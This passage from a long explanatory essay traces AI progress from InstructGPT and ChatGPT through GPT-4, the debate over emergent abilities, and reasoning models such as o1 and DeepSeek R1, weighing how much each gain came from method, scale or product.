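The extra training comes to less than 2% of the original compute. (Davidson and colleagues used a lower figure, 0.31%, to estimate InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain, but the difference matters little here.) The table leaves out the contractors' wages and the failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and experimental runs cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did. They concluded that OpenAI would get more from this kind of training than from making the model bigger, at least for its customers' requests.

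It's less clear how much of this was an advance in algorithms. PPO dated from 2017, and earlier teams had already used human feedback to train models to play Atari games and summarise text. OpenAI's new step was to apply the method to almost anything a customer might ask, which required new data as well as a training procedure.

The choice of training data seems to have mattered a lot. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks with instructions, called FLAN and T0. People preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the one trained only on the contractors' 13,000 or so prompts. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up about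 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

ChatGPT wasn't simply InstructGPT with a chat window. Several things changed between 2020 and the end of 2022.

| Model | Base model | Training after the base model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3 | None | Interface for programmers, with a waitlist |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | GPT-3, in the published tests | Written answers, rankings, reinforcement learning | Interface for programmers |
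| GPT-3.5 series, 2022 | Newer models trained on text and code | Different for different models | Interface for programmers |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 | InstructGPT's method plus dialogue data | Free web page for anyone |

GPT-3.5 is the least documented part of the chain. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI hadn't announced it before ChatGPT came out, and that it was a series of models trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI's launch post gives neither the model's size nor its training compute. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the base model's improvement came from scale and how much came from training on code or changes in method.

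Sources differ on which base model InstructGPT had. The published experiments used GPT-3. But Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history for MIT Technology Review, calls InstructGPT a version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's Liam Fedus told him that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model. OpenAI probably kept the InstructGPT name for newer models after the paper. If so, the developers who said that ChatGPT was little different from its predecessor were comparing it with a stronger model than the one in the experiments.

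Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages in the new dialogue data, with suggestions from a model. According to OpenAI, the company added these conversations to the InstructGPT data, which it rewrote as dialogue. Trainers also ranked alternative replies within real chats, and OpenAI repeated the reinforcement learning several times.

In an example from the launch post, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then went along with the idea as imaginary. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported that InstructGPT handled questions with false premises poorly, and suspected that the cause was a lack of such questions in the training data. The example shows a kind of improvement that users would notice and ordinary benchmarks could easily miss, but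 a single example picked by the company doesn't prove that ChatGPT had solved the problem.

### A launch that surprised its developers

OpenAI didn't expect much from ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes "None of us were that enamored by it", in an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. According to Willison's account of the interview, the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, and went back to it in November when those failed to catch on internally. According to another account that Willison (2023) quotes, employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but Brockman announced a million after five days.

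The estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023 comes from the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that UBS used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic, and that about 13 million people a day visited in January, more than double December's level. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a more exact figure from the same UBS note: 123 million unique visitors in January, up 116% from December, which implies about 57 million in December.

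These are estimates of visits to a website, so they may count someone who used both a phone and a laptop twice, and they include people who looked once and never came back. Wodecki also cites a Similarweb total of 266 million users since launch, but that is far more than the December and January visitors combined, so it probably counts visits instead of people. By April 2025, Fortune (2025) was stating the 100 million figure as fact, without mentioning UBS.

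The record is also a little doubtful, because UBS compared ChatGPT, a free web page, with phone apps that people have to install. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years. Even if the true number of ChatGPT users was half the estimate, the growth was extraordinary, and it lasted. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025, though by then it was running on much better models.

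The people who built ChatGPT didn't think they had made a technical breakthrough. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven, "It's not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously," and said the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, said that ChatGPT differed little from the earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was easier to use and better at working out what people meant. Fedus thought the dialogue data had made a big difference. Leike said the team didn't really understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

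These accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI changed, since they come from people who did the work and had little reason to play it down. They are weaker evidence of why the public responded, because those people were explaining a success after the fact, and the launch post contains no benchmark scores or user tests comparing ChatGPT with the earlier models.

### Method, base model or product?

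The best evidence for instruction training is the blind comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3. The base model, architecture and size stayed the same and compute rose by less than 2%, yet people strongly preferred InstructGPT. That is a step-change in usefulness to the person asking, and neither a web page nor a price cut can explain it.

But people can prefer one model's answers even when that model isn't more capable. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct results, with approximate model sizes.

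| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

Instruction training made no clear difference to the largest model, whose scores with and without it were within about two standard errors of each other. Size made a large difference. People may prefer the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's, but on this task it succeeded in about one in forty attempts, compared with more than one in three for GPT-3. This is only one narrow task, but a ChatGPT built on a model that small would probably have impressed people at first and then disappointed them.

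InstructGPT's behaviour outside its instruction training data also suggests that the base model mattered. Over 96% of that data was in English and very little involved code, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. It had presumably learned those languages and programming in pretraining. The contractors taught it to answer requests, and it did so using knowledge it already had.

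OpenAI's 2022 releases look like a natural experiment in how much the chat page mattered. The company sold instruction-trained models to programmers from January without causing much excitement, and then a similar model became famous within days of getting a free chat page. This suggests that the training was not enough by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later recalled that the company had kept urging outside developers to build a chat product and that nobody quite did.

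Too much changed at once in this experiment. Programmers had to pay, and for most of the InstructGPT project they had to get through a waitlist that had started with OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI had also long restricted the kinds of chatbot that developers could offer. So the modest uptake partly reflects how few people could have tried the models, and is weak evidence of how many would have liked them.

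ChatGPT's model also differed from those already available. text-davinci-002, one of the main models available in 2022, hadn't been trained with PPO, and OpenAI released its PPO-trained successor only days before ChatGPT. None of these earlier models had ChatGPT's dialogue data, which Fedus considered important. When ChatGPT took off, its users were therefore getting a somewhat better model as well as a better interface.

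A chat window wasn't enough either. Fedus told Heaven he thought the odds were against his team because so many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. Those earlier chatbots also let people type a message and get a reply, so the interface probably mattered a great deal once the answers were good enough, and much less before that. This would also explain why such a huge jump in users could follow a modest technical improvement. If people give up on a chatbot below a certain quality, a small step past that point can turn most of the curious into regular users, who show their friends. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the launch.

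A proper test would have offered several models through the same free web page, with the same publicity, and assigned visitors to them at random. The models would have been GPT-3.5 without instruction training but with a carefully written prompt, an InstructGPT-style model, ChatGPT, and a small model with ChatGPT's training. The share of each group that came back a month later would have shown how much the training method and the base model mattered to users. To measure the effect of the product, OpenAI could have offered the finished ChatGPT model to some people through the page and to similar people only through the programmers' interface. No one has published such an experiment, and it would be hard to run now that everyone knows what a chatbot is.

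The fairest reading is probably that instruction training made GPT-3's abilities available to ordinary people, and the free web page attracted those people. Most of the abilities themselves came from scale. InstructGPT is therefore evidence that a cheap advance in method can produce a leap in usefulness, but only when the base model can do much more than its users can get out of it, which won't always be the case. GPT-3 seems to have met that condition in 2022, since two researchers with an hour each could find a prompt that closed about half the gap between it and InstructGPT, while hardly any ordinary user would have known to look for one.

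## 2023: GPT-4, and how smooth progress can look like a jump

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Subscribers used it through the chat window they already knew, so its release isolates the effect of a better model more than ChatGPT's did, which brought a free web page and a better model at the same time. Many subscribers noticed a clear improvement. Yet OpenAI reported that it had predicted the model's final loss by fitting a curve to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

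### What OpenAI measured

The most famous result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the bottom 10%. The gap looks larger in percentiles than in scores because most candidates score near the middle, so a 40% higher score was enough to overtake about four-fifths of them.

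The top-10% figure probably overstated GPT-4's performance. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Eric Martínez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July. Among qualified attorneys, he put it below the median overall and at only the 15th percentile on the written parts. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, points out that OpenAI disclosed too little about the training data for outsiders to judge the result properly. If the data included similar questions, the score overstates the model's ability, though GPT-4 still passed an exam that GPT-3.5 had failed.

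OpenAI also ran a blind comparison on 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. Raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. InstructGPT had beaten plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, those rates correspond to score leads of 0.86 and 1.73, so by this rough measure GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was half as large as the gain from instruction training. The comparison favors instruction training a little, because plain GPT-3 often didn't try to answer the question. Still, it suggests that many everyday requests were easy enough for GPT-3.5 to handle well.

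GPT-4 went through RLHF too. To test whether this helped with exams, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice sections to the base model and to the model after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. So almost all of the ability behind those scores came from the base model, although the test left out the essay questions.

### How much of it was scale?

OpenAI didn't reveal how much of the base model's improvement came from more compute, better data or better algorithms. It withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

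GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it describes as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 68-fold, but its author calls the estimates very uncertain. By Kaplan's formula, that increase would lower the loss by about a fifth without any change in method.

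ChatGPT's users saw the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the size of the increase in scale is unclear because OpenAI never published GPT-3.5's training compute. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives 350 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 and a reported 1.75 trillion for GPT-4, but OpenAI has confirmed neither number.

To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve:

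L(C) = aCᵇ + c

This is a power law in training compute like Kaplan's, with b negative and a constant, c, added for the minimum loss. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, and it was accurate.

The accurate prediction means that the loss followed the expected trend from the small runs to the large one. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was only a matter of scale, or how much better its method was than its predecessor's, because the small models already included whatever improvements OpenAI had made since GPT-3.5. A better method gives a lower curve, and developers can extend a lower curve just as easily as a higher one.

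### From a smooth curve to an abrupt gain

Suppose a task, such as a long calculation, takes ten steps, and any mistake makes the result wrong. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 98% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

| Reliability per step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Ten-step task completed | Fifty-step task completed |
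|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 98%, the average number of correct steps in the ten-step task rises only from 9.0 to 9.8. Yet the model goes from usually failing that task to usually completing it, and its chance of completing the fifty-step task rises from almost zero to more than one in three.

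Real mistakes aren't independent. A model that misreads the question may get several steps wrong at once, and a model that checks its work can correct an error. For a given reliability per step, both effects make success more likely than the formula predicts, so real curves are probably less steep than the ones in the table.

Getting from 90% to 98% is also harder than it looks in the example. The average penalty per step, measured like a language model's loss, has to fall about fivefold, from 0.105 to 0.020. If it fell only as fast as the loss in Kaplan's formula, the improvement would take roughly 10¹⁴ times the compute, far more than OpenAI had. But the average loss includes many tokens that nobody could reliably predict, such as the name of a character who hasn't appeared yet. Errors on steps with one right answer can fall much faster than the average loss, as GPT-3's did in arithmetic.

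### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had noticed sudden gains well before GPT-4. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to make the same jump. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

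One of their examples shows how easily a problem that scale can fix can be mistaken for one that needs a new method. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its design, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones, and suggested training a similarly large model that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

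Smaller models have also outperformed larger ones. On 14 tasks, GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance despite using less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from better data, including more code and more languages, and from other changes such as splitting numbers into digits. No one has tested each change separately because it would cost too much.

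Some methods help only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. In one set of experiments, instruction training lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it only at 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, other researchers got instruction training to improve an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. So the threshold may depend on the combination of method and model, and later research can lower it.

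In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their model is close to the ten-step example. If the loss on each token of an answer is L, the chance of getting that token right is e^(−L). For an answer of n tokens, the chance that every token is right is roughly e^(−nL), and the expected number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − e^(−L)). As L falls smoothly, the chance of a fully correct answer can stay near zero and then rise sharply, while the expected number of wrong tokens changes steadily.

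They tested this on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When they counted how many tokens they'd have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as the models got larger.

Small tests can also make a model appear to lack an ability that it has to a slight degree. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will get nothing right on about 90% of tests with a hundred questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original pass-or-fail scoring.

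They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, where over 92% of the abilities Wei had listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring methods. One accepted only an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model gave the right option the highest probability. Under the second method, a model that raises the right option's probability from 5% to 30% gets no credit if another option has 31%. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities directly. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in small image-recognition networks by choosing a strict pass mark.

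Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in models that scored close to chance. But they thought strict scoring could explain only part of the pattern, since jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require long answers that a single mistake could spoil. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the published examples of emergent abilities were artefacts, but they didn't claim that large models can't have such abilities.

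Other researchers thought this still left a lot unexplained. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance which scores will jump, or when. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said some jumps remain even with continuous measures.

The best evidence for Tamkin's view comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their losses with their results on 12 sets of questions. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

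Strict scoring doesn't seem to explain this threshold. One of the eight sets that improved from the start, a reading test called RACE, was multiple choice, like the exam questions. The threshold also remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer on the exams. But performance rose gradually after the threshold, so a user who tried a model just past that point would have found it only slightly better than guessing.

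In these experiments, models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss. That suggests a better training method could get a model past a threshold without extra compute by lowering the loss enough. But Du and colleagues didn't test this for new methods, because they kept the text, tokenization and architecture fixed. A loss of 2.2 on their text also has no special meaning for models trained on other text.

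*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These models were small and far from being usable chatbots. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

A practical way to settle a particular case is to look for a smooth measure that predicts, before training finishes, whether the model will be able to do the task. OpenAI did this for some programming problems. Each attempt at a problem passes or fails, but OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It was less successful with a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing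 worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### What survives for a user

Someone who asks for a program usually wants one that runs. Wei made a similar point in reply to the criticism, arguing that for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer matters. If a model used to get nine steps out of ten right but the final result wrong, and now usually gets all ten steps right, its user has gained something new, even if a researcher could have drawn the improvement as a smooth line.

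But many requests allow partial credit. A letter with one clumsy sentence is still useful, and a list of ten gift ideas with two bad ones is fine. People also differ in how much checking they'll put up with, so even for a strict task, a chatbot doesn't become useful to everyone at the same level of reliability. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. Across millions of users and tasks, many small jumps in usefulness probably average out to a gradual improvement.

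This may be why GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, which its predecessor failed, yet win only about 70% of blind comparisons. In the table, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 98% increases the success rate by 8 percentage points on a one-step task and by 47 on a ten-step task. People who mostly asked short, easy questions had little room to notice an improvement, while those who wanted long pieces of reasoning may well have felt they had a different kind of tool.

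So a method with a modest compute-equivalent gain could feel like a leap if the previous model's performance on many valuable tasks was just below what users would accept. More compute could have the same effect. A user who feels a sudden improvement therefore has good evidence that the model has become more useful, but hardly any evidence that its developer has found a new method.

### Thirty-three months or four

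OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 about 33 months later, in March 2023. If the outside estimates are right, training compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 each year over that period. Researchers and programmers could see the progress along the way in models such as InstructGPT and the GPT-3.5 models of 2022.

Most people saw none of this. They first encountered ChatGPT after its release on 30 November 2022 and heard about GPT-4, another clear improvement, within four months. Someone whose last chatbot was the help window on a bank's website saw all the progress made in the two and a half years since GPT-3 in one evening. *Emergence* (2025) compares the effect of ChatGPT's release to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water turning into ice. The comparison seems fair for public opinion, but not for the technology.

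The release dates also hid when the models were trained. ChatGPT's base model finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished in August of that year. So OpenAI was already testing and adjusting GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT. If OpenAI had released each model soon after training it, the public would have seen GPT-3.5 in the first half of 2022 and GPT-4 that autumn, and might have been less shocked.

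Release timing can't explain the bar exam scores or the blind comparison, which compare the two models directly. It mainly affects what pace people consider normal. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity against the earlier trend, and most of the public had no earlier trend to extend. Anyone who took the winter of 2022–2023 as the usual pace would have expected another improvement as large as GPT-4 by the summer, but OpenAI released no successor that summer.

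## 2024 to early 2025: training models to reason

After GPT-4, researchers kept finding ways to get better answers from existing models. One of the simplest was to have a model write out its working before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to do this well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and explained its training method. These models went from solving about one in eight problems on a hard maths exam to about three in four, probably with little extra training compute. This is the best candidate since ChatGPT for a sudden improvement that came from a new method.

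### Gains without a new base model

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token is "the" or the answer to a long calculation. If it has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit into one pass through the network. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out the steps first, so that it can use each step to work out the next.

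In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models eight maths problems with worked solutions, then asked a new question. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model shown only the answers to the earlier problems replied 27. With worked solutions in the prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Including worked solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, it helped very little or lowered scores.

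The extra tokens alone did little to improve the model's answers. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of its working, or gave the working only after the answer, it did about as well as with no working. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions with correct answers and found sound reasoning in all but two.

Other methods gave a model tools, or had it produce many answers and picked one. Davidson and colleagues converted published results for these methods into compute-equivalent gains. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one.

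| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
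| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on cleaned science text, plus a majority vote | Over 2,000 on two maths tests, over 6 on two science tests | About 10% | Over 64 times for maths, over 16 for science |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because each comes from tests that suit the method. A calculator may let a model match a far larger one at arithmetic, but it won't help the model write a better letter. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they didn't know how much the methods would help when combined. Still, like GPT-3 before them, these models could do more than they showed when simply asked a question.

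### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A prompt can only bring out skills that the model already has, so developers turned to reinforcement learning to improve those skills. The reward model in RLHF can give high scores to bad answers, but maths and programming allow a simpler reward, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this most fully for R1-Zero, an experimental model it made on the way to R1. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded each solution for a correct final answer and for keeping the working separate from the answer, but it didn't judge the working. The training algorithm then compared each reward with the others in the group:

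advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and three are correct. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

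| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct solution most strongly when correct solutions are rare. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. So the method needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and a weak base model may have very few.

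DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, needs less computation than PPO, the related algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO usually trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Like OpenAI's method, GRPO limits how far the model can change in a single update and penalizes it for drifting from a reference model.

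R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. Over the run, its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although it was not rewarded for length. It also checked its work more and tried more alternative approaches, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

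### The scores of o1 and R1-Zero

Both companies tested their models on the 2024 AIME, a math exam for strong American high-school students. The table combines figures from DeepSeek's paper and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In a majority vote, the model answers the same question many times and its most common answer is scored.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
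| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 answers) |
| o1-preview, the version released in September 2024 | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 answers) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 answers) |
| R1-Zero before reinforcement learning | 15.6% | Not given |
| R1-Zero after reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 answers) |

(OpenAI reports 12% for GPT-4o in its text but 9.3% in its table.) OpenAI raised o1's score to 93% by using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers.

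R1-Zero is the cleaner comparison because DeepSeek started from a known base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and added only reinforcement learning. Neither a larger model nor more pretraining can explain the rise. OpenAI hasn't said which base model o1 uses or how much compute its training took. But in the GPT-4o row, using 64 times the compute on each question added only about 4 points, so o1's lead can't have come just from more inference compute. o1 also needed training that made the extra compute useful.

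The gains extended to other subjects with definite answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. In OpenAI's blind comparison, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some kinds of writing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that it was surprisingly hard to invent puzzles o1 couldn't solve, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

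R1-Zero wasn't a good chatbot either. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and in one test it followed detailed instructions less than half the time. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable step-by-step reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that included human-style preferences. On AlpacaEval, an automated test of general helpfulness, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6, while the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. R1's maths ability came mostly from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and the training that made it a better chatbot was much closer to ChatGPT's.

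OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both overtook o1 within a year, and OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated. By 2026, training models to reason had become standard practice among leading developers, so anyone who uses one of their chatbots now is probably using a model trained this way.

### What the gain cost

The extra training cost little compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours of graphics-chip time, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates about 20% for R1. The lower figure relies on DeepSeek's own paper, so it's probably more accurate for R1-Zero, but R1 went through additional stages. Even the higher estimate comes to only about $1 million, while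 leading companies often spend tens of millions on pretraining a model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*.

Reasoning models cost more to use, because users pay for the reasoning as well as the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with its extended thinking mode on as with it off. At the same price per token, an answer would cost 10 to 20 times as much.

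Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the compute-equivalent gain at roughly 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about which reasoning model came from which base model and on how long each model worked on a problem. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no gain. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph.

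It's less clear how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning. Epoch AI attributes about half to each, based on the Claude models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Epoch AI's data on the same models but concludes that most of the gain came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example. They may disagree partly because they count "longer" differently. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Epoch AI credits that difference to training, whereas Ord compares the models at equal length. In both accounts, training was essential, because the older models couldn't make good use of so many tokens.

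### Did the base model already have the answers?

R1-Zero's base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. The training may have taught it nothing new and only made its best solutions come up more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. The paper's measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

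Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on the first to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 99% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), but the trained model solves only the first. The training makes the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts.

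Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models were also fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions themselves.

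Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and for five out of six they found at least one sound solution. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test.

DeepSeek's own account is consistent with this. Its researchers say the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had substantial potential for reasoning, and that its pretraining text included a lot of maths and code. The text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some reasoning from those too.

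But Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models and short training runs. Their maths models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would eventually beat its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for curriculum training, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

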